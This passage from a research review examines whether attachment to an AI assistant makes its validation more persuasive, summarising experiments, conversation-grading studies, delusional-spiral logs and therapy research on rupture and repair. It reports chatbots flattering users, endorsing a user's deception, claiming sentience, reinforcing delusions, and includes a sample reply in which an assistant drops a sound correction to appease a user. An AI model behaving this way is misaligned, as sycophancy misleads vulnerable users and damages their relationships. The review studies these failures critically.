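| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 | +13% |

"Repair" covers apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where conviction rose by about 2 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. Participants in these dilemmas also wrote letters to the other person. Three quarters of the letters apologised or admitted fault when the AI had disapproved, compared with half when it had approved.

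This is strong evidence that one short conversation can change how people see a quarrel, but weaker evidence that the live chats did harm. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts, and no outsider judged who was right, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have had good reason to. The study also measured what people intended to do about the conflict, not whether they later apologised.

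### Tone, traits and trust

One of the experiments with imagined dilemmas also tested whether a friendly tone makes approval more persuasive, which bears on attachment. Half of the replies had a neutral tone, and the team had GPT-4o rewrite the other half in the tone of a close friend ("Hey there", "I'm here for you"). The friendly tone did not make approval more convincing. Its estimated extra effect on conviction was −0.07 points (interval −0.51 to 0.38), compared with about 2 points for approval itself, so a large extra effect is unlikely. The result for willingness to repair is less certain, because the interval includes an extra drop of 0.65 points, about half the size of approval's own effect.

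Participants read a friendly paragraph, but they had no bond or history with the adviser and nothing to lose by dismissing it. Still, the result suggests that if attachment makes validation more persuasive, it does so through something other than a friendly tone.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of validation barely changed when they adjusted for age, gender, personality, familiarity with AI and attitudes to it, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. But the adjustment reveals little about who is *more* susceptible. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the average effect should stay the same even if some people were much easier to sway than others.

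The team also tested whether participants' traits changed these effects and found little evidence that they did. A positive attitude to AI strengthened the effect of approval on conviction in an experiment with imagined dilemmas, but not in the live chats. None of the traits was attachment to an AI, so the study does not estimate d.

In the remaining experiment with imagined dilemmas, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, although GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed human's integrity about a point more, but his approval swayed them no more than the AI's did. Bayes' rule gives more weight to an adviser who seems more honest, so this result counts somewhat against the idea that attachment makes validation harder to resist by raising trust.

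However, participants who considered the adviser more objective were swayed more, as the calculation with the flatterer would predict. Perceived objectivity may match assumed candour more closely than a general belief in someone's integrity does. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity only after reading the reply, so they may have considered it objective because the reply had convinced them.

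Approval may also sway people by keeping their attention on their own side, whatever they think of the adviser. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the approving model's messages mentioned the other person's perspective, far fewer than with the disapproving model. A user who spends eight exchanges on her own reasons in a dispute with her sister may forget to consider her sister's. If this is the main way approval sways people, attachment might add little, because the replies would narrow an unattached user's attention just as much.

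### The missing neutral reply

The equation for J compares a validating reply with a neutral one, but these experiments compared approval with disapproval. Some of the one-point difference in the live chats may therefore exist because the disapproving model made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which also looks at effects over time, includes a neutral assistant for this reason.

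Using a comparison group that has no AI can even reverse the result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot whose instructions made it more sycophantic, and some with nobody.

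The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot cancelled much of this convergence but did not significantly push people apart.

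The likely reason is that even a biased chatbot's answers included things people had not considered. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. This benefit may not carry over to the woman's question. A chatbot can explain the risks of an investment to someone who has never thought about them, but its only information about her sister is what she has typed. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that talking to a somewhat sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than not talking to one.

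People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did. Frequent use is not the same as attachment, but the result does not support the idea that familiarity alone makes people easier to flatter.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The versions had similar general knowledge. After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was still right on 82% of questions, the ordinary one on 60% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%.

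Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions. The objective version received the lowest ratings. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that users did not want extra sycophancy and even enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less.

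Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between the versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. However, the overall difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In a second experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the final emails were about equally good in all groups.

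So in everyday tasks, an agreeable assistant may spare people doubts they would otherwise have had more than it changes their minds. The objective version's instructions changed both its tone and how often it disagreed. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two, so the ratings do not show that people dislike the truth itself.

### When people notice flattery

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and compliments separately. In their study, 224 Americans each discussed driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot also paid compliments ("That's an excellent point!") and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

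Participants rated the agreeing chatbot less authentic than the balanced one when both were complimentary (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but more authentic when both were neutral in tone (4.09 against 3.71). Perceived authenticity predicted trust, so through perceived authenticity, agreement lowered trust when it came with compliments and raised it when the tone was neutral. Compliments also increased trust separately, by making the chatbot feel more like a social companion.

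The chatbot's agreement seemed candid when its tone was neutral, but compliments made it look like flattery. One participant who had the neutral version denied that it agreed because of its programming and explained, "I think I was making good points". Several who had the complimentary version complained that it was too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man".

The effect on authenticity was small, and participants found the chatbots about equally complimentary (4.97 against 4.81). The conversations lasted about six minutes and did not change attitudes to driverless cars overall. Among people with a clear initial opinion, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 57% after talking to the neutral, balanced one. But this comparison was exploratory, and the average shift was no larger with the agreeing chatbot.

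The experiment therefore shows more about whom people trust than about what they come to believe, and it doesn't show how an attached user would take the compliments. A stranger may see them as a sales technique, but the woman, who has heard kind words from her assistant for months, might see them as affection. If so, she would lose one of the few warning signs that people seem to use, though Sun and Wang did not test this.

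Many people miss the signs of sycophancy anyway. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on problem-solving tasks with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half of them noticed no difference, and another five attributed the difference to other features, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. The other seven made comments that at least hinted at the difference in sycophancy. One of them said that agreement made him more sceptical and that he would rather have a rude chatbot.

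Neutral wording probably makes flattery harder to spot in personal advice too. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's account of the *Science* study, describes someone who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model endorsed his behavior in language that sounds like analysis, replying that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand the relationship.

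The same account reports that participants found the approving and disapproving models equally objective, which suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is rather thin, because according to the preprint, only 7% of participants with the approving model and 8% with the disapproving one mentioned objectivity when they wrote down their impressions. The disapproving model was not objective either, since it was instructed to find fault with the user whatever had happened.

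Noticing flattery does not always protect people. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected it was flattering him, but his delusion continued. They also cite studies in which some people who detected sycophancy became sceptical while others accepted or even welcomed it. The simulated user does better than these people because she wants only to know the truth. A real person who has just fallen out with her sister may also want reassurance that it was not her fault.

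Validation can affect people's judgement without attachment. The participants in the live chats had never used that chatbot before, yet eight exchanges made a difference of about a point in how right they felt. A bond may still make the effect larger. The scale left room for a larger effect, since the average conviction of people who had the approving model works out at about 5.2 out of 7.

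## Whether attachment adds to the effect of validation

A direct test would measure how attached people are to an assistant they already use, randomly give them validating or neutral replies, and check whether validation affects the more attached users more strongly. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from a three-week trial that did not measure attachment, a week of real conversations with Claude in which researchers did not control the replies, and accounts from people who formed strong bonds with a chatbot, some of whom came to serious harm.

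### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

The trial is the largest of five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and seven colleagues. Ibrahim also led the *Nature* experiment on warm models. The five studies had 3,075 American participants in total, and all of them concerned personal advice and used GPT-4o. A sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views, while a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. GPT-4o leans towards agreement even when not instructed to, so the team used a model to remove any remaining validation from each neutral reply. Both versions had the same instructions about tone.

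For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic version, the neutral version, a challenging version that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no AI. People with an AI were to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They chose topics in which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

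| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 smaller |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |
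| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference |

By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family. But the effect is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be more inclined to ask the AI only about 55 times in 100.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic version from the start, and the feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the feeling of being understood declined over four weeks. The results may differ because everyone in the newer trial discussed personal problems, while half of Kirk's participants discussed policy.

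Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice, the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Certainty did not explain the shift, and people with the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. The researchers randomly assigned the version of the AI but not people's feelings, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the effects of the version.

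The lower satisfaction with social life also seems to come from comparing other people with the AI. People who used the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average, while for those who used the sycophantic AI the difference was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic AI's users saw others just as often but may have come to find them less understanding.

A shorter experiment in the series, with 592 people, had a similar result after one conversation. People who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26).

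This is evidence that validation makes people feel close to an assistant and more willing to return to it, which is the third route that can look like moderation. It does not show that closeness makes validation more convincing. People who used the sycophantic version reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the other versions' advice. But they might act on it because they liked the advice, rather than because they felt close to the assistant.

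Another study, of 1,099 people, is more relevant to the woman's quarrel with her sister. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This makes it more plausible that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies, although blaming someone is not quite the same as feeling in the right.

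A stranger may dismiss "you've been more than patient" from a program she opened ten minutes ago. If validation has little effect on strangers' views of a conflict, b in the equation for J is small, but d, the extra effect on attached users, could still be large.

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had three exchanges each with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective.

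This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want extra sycophancy. However, their ordinary chatbot was already quite agreeable, whereas Ibrahim's team had removed the validation from the neutral one. People may want some validation without wanting more than assistants already give.

### The moderator tests

The researchers also tested, as they had announced in advance, whether sycophancy affected some people more than others. In the three-week trial, the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and their prior trust in AI advice did not change the size of the effect on any primary outcome. In the experiment with 592 people, closeness to the friend, relative or partner did not change the effect on either primary outcome. In another experiment, in which 391 people rated how supportive the AI had been, neither frequency of AI use nor the kind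 of confidant changed the effect.

Attachment to the AI was not among the moderators. Prior trust in AI advice was the closest one, but a person can trust AI advice in general without caring about any particular assistant. The woman might miss her assistant badly and still think that most AI advice is poor.

The trial could hardly have tested attachment as a moderator anyway, because participants had never used the AI before and it kept no memory of them between conversations. Measuring their attachment in week three would not have solved this. By then the AI's behaviour would have influenced the scores. People who had become attached to the flattering version might differ from those who had become attached to the neutral one, so comparing the two groups would lose the benefit of random assignment.

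The choice of outcomes also limits the tests. The trial had four primary outcomes: preference for AI over people as a source of advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, and a flattering view of oneself. Sycophancy had a clear average effect only on the first. None of the four measures J, how sure people are that they are right about a particular matter.

### How large a difference the tests could detect

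Even for the moderators that the researchers did test, a negative result excludes only large differences. Suppose two groups have n people each. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The trial had about 341 people per group, so the smallest effect it could reliably detect was

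2.8 × √(2/341) ≈ 0.21

The main effect of 0.19 was therefore close to the limit already.

To test a moderator in the simplest way, researchers split each group at the median, for example into people with more and less trust in AI. There are now four groups of about 170. The extra effect, d, is a difference between two differences, and all four averages contribute error to it:

2.8 × √(4/170) ≈ 0.43

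That is more than twice the main effect. If sycophancy shifted people with low trust by 0.095 standard deviations and people with high trust by 0.285, the average would still be 0.19, but the second group would be three times as susceptible. A trial of this size would detect that difference only about one time in four. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,500 people across the sycophantic and neutral groups, which had 682.

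Using each participant's exact score instead of splitting the scores at the median lowers the threshold from 0.43 to about 0.34 if the scores are normally distributed. That is still well above the main effect. Attachment could be harder to test than trust, because strongly attached users are probably a minority. If only a fifth of the participants were attached, comparing them with the rest would need a difference of about 0.54.

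These tests therefore make it unlikely that sycophancy affects only lonely or trusting people. Such people could still be twice or even three times as susceptible as everyone else, and the tests provide no information about people who are attached to their assistant.

### Attachment in a week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to grade attachment in real conversations. The team, mostly from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, took 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models instead of human reviewers. A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,233.

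| Grade | What the model looked for |
|---|---|
| None | A practical relationship focused on tasks |
| Mild | Comfortable fondness and pleasant routines, with self-worth independent of the AI |
| Moderate | A strong tie that replaces human relationships ("you understand me better than anyone") |
| Severe | An identity bound up with the AI ("I don't know who I am without you") |

The model separately graded dependence, vulnerability (such as a crisis or isolation) and "authority projection", which means treating the AI's judgement as superior to one's own. Users with moderate or severe attachment most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and romantic relationships were also common. Nearly all were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had invented for it.

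Sharma and colleagues then looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's false suspicion or write every message he sends to his girlfriend. Moderate or severe risk was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in software development. When beliefs were at risk, the most common cause was sycophantic validation and the most common subject was what somebody else thought or felt. The woman's question about why her sister talked to their cousins is of this kind.

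For conversations with at least a moderate risk, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but none of distorted value judgements. Some users had adopted a conspiracy theory and ended relationships because of it. Others had sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

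Most people with distorted beliefs expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of distorted beliefs received a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those with distorted actions received a lower share. People apparently notice when a message damages a relationship, but someone who believes something false has no obvious reason to complain.

Conversations with more attachment were more likely to be risky. Among the risky ones, signs of actual distortion became steadily more common as attachment rose. These signs were most strongly associated with attachment and authority projection, and less strongly with vulnerability and dependence.

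The second result comes closest to directly answering the title question. It compares attached and unattached people who have all had a risky conversation, which partly rules out the possibility that attached users simply receive more validation. However, "at least moderate" covers a wide range, so attached users may still have received more or stronger validation than unattached users. Sharma and colleagues suggest one reason attachment might matter: attached users may put pleasing the AI above their own interests.

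The study also has no data for the neutral column, because the model checked only risky conversations for signs of distortion. The data therefore cannot separate c from d, and attached users might have been more prone to distorted beliefs even without validation.

### Other explanations for the link

One model graded both attachment and distortion from the same transcript. If a man writes, "You're the only one who sees what my family is doing to me," that sentence could raise his attachment grade and also count as a sign that he has adopted a false belief. If the model treats dramatic language as evidence of both, the two grades will be correlated even if attachment and distortion are unrelated.

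The checks on the grading do not rule this out. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade in 74% of cases. It was within one grade in 96%, but that is a lenient standard with only four grades. For the signs of actual distortion, the team had only a handful of real examples to use in adjusting its instructions.

Sometimes a user's attachment and delusion are the same thing, as when he believes that he has awakened a conscious being who loves him. His conversation would probably score highly for both. Such cases may be common among people who come to harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users and the people around them. Belief in AI consciousness was the most frequent theme, present in 47 of the 102 cases with delusions.

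Vulnerability could also produce the link. People in distress may be more likely to become attached and, separately, more likely to adopt false beliefs. The following numbers are invented, and attachment has no effect at all in them:

| | Share who are vulnerable | Distortion if vulnerable | Distortion if not | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | 70% | 6% | 1% | 4.5% |
| Unattached | 10% | 6% | 1% | 1.5% |

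Distortion is three times as common among attached users as among unattached users, but only because more of the attached users are vulnerable. Among vulnerable users, distortion would be equally common whether or not they were attached.

There is some direct evidence that distress comes before attachment. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Participants repeatedly said they turned to the AI because they were lonely, and most described a lack of family support. Others were going through exams or a breakup. Several of these circumstances could also make a person less critical of a comforting answer.

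Vulnerability had a weaker association with signs of distortion than attachment did, which counts against this explanation. If vulnerability alone were responsible, its association should be the stronger one, provided the model graded both equally well. But the model could grade only what people revealed. A bereavement or a debt is easy to mention in a chat, while a long-standing tendency towards suspicious thinking may not show until the AI has started to encourage it. Sharma and colleagues examined each factor separately, so their results do not show whether attachment still matters among equally vulnerable people.

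Conversation length could also make attachment and harm appear together, because a longer conversation gives a person more chances to show both affection and harm. The summaries of severe attachment describe long conversations, some with 200 or more exchanges. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of containing a visible sign of distortion, such a sign would appear in about 1% of conversations with 10 exchanges and 9.5% of those with 100, regardless of how the users felt about the AI.

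Attached users are probably also more likely to report what happened. The model can count a regretted message only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it. The woman would tell her assistant that evening that her sister had stopped answering, but a man who had used Claude once to draft a breakup text might never open the conversation again. This would make harm look rarer among unattached users than it is.

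The order of events is also unclear because the model graded each conversation as a whole. A user who believes that Claude has exposed a plot against him may become attached to Claude because of that belief. Someone who is fond of an assistant but distrusts its flattery may also stop using it before forming a strong bond, so the attached users who remain would be those who believed the flattery all along.

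These problems make the link weak evidence that attachment adds to the effect of validation. The link could still be useful to developers, because a user who says that nobody else understands him may be at higher risk whether or not his attachment is the cause. But it would be premature to conclude that assistants would do less harm if people were less fond of them.

### Logs of delusional spirals

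The most severe cases are "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. Many of the 19 came from a support group for users harmed by chatbots. Some believed they had made scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed that their chatbot was a conscious being whose makers might erase it.

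A language model labelled each message using 28 categories. The paper reports that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in one passage, and more than 80% in another. Both figures overstate how often the chatbots endorsed what the user said, because the category includes summarising the user's last message, which therapists do too. The share of chatbot messages that gave the user or his ideas grand significance, 37.5%, is more informative.

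All 19 users expressed friendship towards the chatbot. The paper gives the number who expressed romantic interest as 19 in one place and 15 in another. Either way, essentially every user had a bond with the chatbot, which limits what can be learned about attachment from the logs. Judging whether 19 out of 19 is remarkable would require knowing how many equally heavy users become fond of a chatbot *without* losing touch with reality. If nearly all of them do, the bond does not distinguish the people who came to harm. Moore and colleagues had no such comparison group, excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, and do not present their sample as representative.

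In the logs, when a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, although people who already planned to talk for a long time may be more affectionate. Here the user's affection changes what the chatbot writes, so an attached user may receive more false statements, whether or not attachment makes them harder to resist.

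In the same data, users were 0.4 times as likely as usual to voice a delusion soon after expressing romantic interest. If affection made people more deluded from one moment to the next, delusions should be more common at these points. But the drop may only reflect people talking about one thing at a time, and a bond could still affect their judgement over weeks.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 such users to test whether a chatbot influences a person's delusions or only echoes them, in which case they would have developed much the same way without it. The team built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will be delusional from all the earlier ones, with the influence of each message fading over time. The model fitted the data far better when the chatbot's messages could influence the user's.

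A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect had a half-life of only 0.46 turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect was larger. Over whole conversations, the strongest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to keep endorsing it.

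This model also estimates how strongly each person responds to the chatbot, which is close to what the title question requires. The average was 1.25 on the model's scale, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between people, so some users responded much more strongly than others. If attachment makes validation harder to resist, more attached users should have higher values. Mehta and colleagues did not test this, and 19 people would be too few for a reliable answer. They warn that even the differences between people are uncertain in such a small sample.

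The order of messages also does not prove that the chatbot caused the delusions. A user who has not slept for two nights may write things that draw a delusional reply, then become more deluded because he still has not slept. The best evidence would come from an experiment that varied what the chatbot told such people, but as the team points out, that would be unethical.

Most of the logs whose model is known came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals. It used 677 test conversations built from the transcripts of 18 people who had been through such spirals. Because it tested only chatbots, its results concern how much harmful validation people may receive, not how they respond to it.

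### What people in AI romances report

Most of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants thought their relationship with an AI had been good for them, and none were selected for having been harmed. The participants' accounts give some idea of what validation is like for someone attached to an AI.

A companion's support seems to have helped some users. One woman's companion kept telling her she was funnier and cleverer than she thought and should go and talk to people. She started college feeling more confident and made many friends. Another woman took her medication more regularly because her companion encouraged her to. A man whose companion helped him manage exam stress stopped taking his medication and gave up therapy. He says his anxiety is much better, but it is usually better to make that decision with a therapist.

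These stories fit the prediction from psychotherapy research that a bond makes advice easier to accept, whether the advice is good or bad, but they can't confirm it. Nobody knows what the first woman would have done after the same pep talk from a chatbot she had never used, and all 16 were volunteers who described their own past. Chen and Hiniker say that readers should not treat the reported effects as causal.

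Four of the 16 participants had wondered whether their companion could reach them outside the computer, in this life or after death, or firmly believed that it could. One man heard a noise while cycling home in tears and stopped to look for his companion. He later described this as a sign of how fixated he had become. Another participant said he starts to think of his companion as a real person when he is depressed, and knows at other times that this is wrong. For him, attachment and low mood seem to work together, which would make them hard to separate in any study that measures each only once.

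A 21-year-old woman said that her AI companion had eased her worries by giving her what seemed like the right answer. She did not know whether it was right or "just the answer I wanted to hear", but thought it had helped her either way. This resembles the three-week trial, in which people returned to the sycophantic AI because they felt understood, although they were no more certain of their views. An attached user may therefore keep going to an assistant for approval without fully believing it, and an experiment that measures only conviction would miss this.

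## How attached users take disagreement and correction

Suppose the assistant, which has mostly taken the woman's side so far, now tells her that she may be wrong about her sister. This is a **correction**, a reply that tells the user that their belief, plan or act is mistaken or harmful. It might hurt her more than it would from a program she hardly knows, or she might take it better because she trusts the assistant. Psychotherapists have the same problem when they tell a client something unwelcome, and they have a procedure for when it goes badly.

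### Rupture and repair

A **rupture** is a strain in the emotional bond between client and therapist, or a breakdown in their cooperation on goals or tasks. In a withdrawal rupture, the client pulls back from the therapist or the work, for example by giving one-word answers or telling stories that avoid the point. In a confrontation rupture, the client opposes the therapist, perhaps by complaining about her or rejecting her suggestions. Some ruptures combine the two.

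Repair begins when the therapist notices the strain. She invites the client to talk about it, acknowledges what he experienced without arguing over whether he should have felt that way, and admits her part in the problem. Then they return to the task, ideally with a better understanding of what the client needs.

*Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) includes part of a session with a 16-year-old who has borderline personality disorder, a condition that makes emotions and relationships unstable. The patient says only that things are "not good". The therapist asks one question after another, and the patient mostly answers "I do not know". Finally, the therapist covers most of the steps of repair in a few sentences, saying that they seem to be stuck, suggesting that all these questions may feel like pressure, and asking whether that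 is so.

Ruptures are common even when therapy is going well. Observers who coded the complete treatments of ten such adolescents found at least one rupture in 72% of sessions. Another team, whose patients had various diagnoses, found one in almost every session. Questionnaires pick up fewer ruptures than observers do, so developers who relied on users to report when an assistant had upset them would probably miss many cases.

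### How good the evidence for repair is

Therapy clients with more or worse ruptures tend to do less well. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of r = −0.21 between ruptures and outcome, or about 4% of the variance. The meta-analysis covers only four publications with 301 clients, and 12 of its 18 correlations come from one study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, more ruptures in the fifteenth session went with worse symptoms but better social functioning. With so few people, the link with social functioning could be chance, but it could also mean that some late arguments are useful.

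The main evidence on repair, which Babl and colleagues did not examine, is an earlier meta-analysis by Eubanks and colleagues of 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Schenk and colleagues report that it found a correlation of r = 0.29 between repair and outcome (interval 0.10 to 0.47). This is almost the same as the correlation for the alliance as a whole, but much less precise.

As with the alliance, the correlation does not show whether repair or recovery comes first. It was 0.13 when researchers measured repair only in early sessions and 0.38 when they measured it over the whole treatment. Schenk and colleagues find this encouraging, since later sessions should depend less on the personality a patient arrived with. But we would expect the same pattern if recovery makes repair easier, because more patients have begun to recover by the later sessions.

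A better test is to train some therapists in repair and see whether their patients do better. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (Boswell, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the latest meta-analysis of such training found no statistically significant effect on patients' outcomes, although an earlier one had found a benefit. The training seemed to work better in cognitive behavioural therapy than in psychodynamic therapy. The paper adds that there is little precise evidence about which repair strategy works for which kind of rupture.

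Training therapists may still change how patients behave. In one study that Schenk and colleagues describe, patients became less inclined to go along with their therapists and more inclined to speak openly after the therapists learned to handle ruptures. Patients who expressed themselves tended to do better, while those who appeased or blamed their therapist tended to do worse. This fits the earlier evidence on deference, in which clients kept their disagreement to themselves. If this pattern carries over to chatbots, an attached user who immediately accepts every correction may not be taking correction well.

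Repair is a sensible idea for an assistant, but the evidence for it is limited. It doesn't always work even for human therapists. Among the adolescents with borderline personality disorder, those who dropped out had more ruptures per session than those who stayed, although therapists tried to repair the same proportion of ruptures in both groups.

### One correction and three replies

In the invented case, the woman writes that her sister told the cousins about the divorce to turn the family against her. The assistant answers that it has heard only her side, that nothing she has described shows what her sister intended, and that she could ask her sister before cutting her off. The woman replies, "I thought you of all people understood me."

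That is a confrontation rupture. She could instead have withdrawn by writing "ok, you're probably right" and asking for a pasta recipe. The assistant would probably treat that as agreement, and so would a researcher counting accepted corrections.

The assistant could give in and say, "I'm so sorry. I can hear how much that hurt, and I should have been on your side. You know your sister. If you say she wanted to turn them against you, I believe you."

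It could refuse bluntly: "My assessment has not changed. You have no evidence of what your sister intended."

Or the AI could address the hurt and keep the correction by saying, "I think I hurt you just now. You told me something painful and I went straight to your sister's possible reasons, so it may have sounded as if I was taking her side. Is that how it felt? I still don't think we know why she told them. If you want, we can work out what you would ask her."

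| Step | Giving in | Blunt refusal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the strain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invites her to talk about it | No | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges her experience | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owns a share | Yes, for having disagreed | No | Yes, for how it disagreed |
| Returns to the task with the correction intact | No | Yes | Yes |

A therapist would usually wait for an answer before bringing up the sister again. An assistant has less time, because the woman has no appointment next week and may close the app. She can also ask another assistant the same question and get its approval within a minute. That is a reason to put the correction in the same message as the invitation to talk, although it makes the invitation feel a little less genuine.

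### Why giving in can look like repair

Giving in includes three of the five steps, the ones the woman is most likely to notice. The important difference is that the assistant apologises for having disagreed at all, instead of for rushing past her feelings as it does in the repair. It therefore withdraws the correction without any new reason to think it was wrong.

The immediate results are also similar. Either reply would probably calm her, though giving in might do so faster, and both could get a good score if she rated the conversation afterwards. Even psychotherapy researchers could mistake giving in for repair. Many of them ask clients to rate the alliance after each session, then infer a rupture from a sudden drop and a repair from the recovery. A therapist who abandoned every unwelcome remark could produce the same pattern. Developers who judge their assistants by users' ratings have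 the same difficulty.

Under Babl and colleagues' definition, therapists can cause ruptures too, including by withdrawing from the work of therapy. An assistant that drops a correction to end an awkward moment arguably withdraws in this way. The woman feels better, but she and the assistant are no longer working on whether she should cut off her sister.

A very small study suggests that soothing a patient after a rupture is not enough. It compared three adolescents who recovered from borderline personality disorder with three who did not, using a nine-stage model of repair that runs from acknowledging the rupture through exploring and negotiating to closure. The recovered patients' therapists reached the later stages more often. Six patients are too few to establish a rule, and a patient who is recovering may be easier to negotiate with.

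Sometimes the assistant should change its mind. Therapists depart from their plans after a rupture, and Boswell and colleagues regard this flexibility as a skill. Bayes' rule, used earlier to work out how much evidence a flatterer's agreement provides, also helps here. The woman's complaint that the assistant doesn't understand her is about as likely whether her sister meant harm or not, so it should barely change the odds that the sister did. If the woman adds that a cousin has shown her a message in which her sister calls her unfit to have custody, the assistant should revise its view, because that is far more likely if the sister meant harm.

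An assistant could therefore check whether the user has added a fact or only expressed displeasure. Current assistants do not seem to distinguish the two reliably. In Anthropic's sample of real conversations, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users had objected to something it said.

### Whether feeling understood makes people more open

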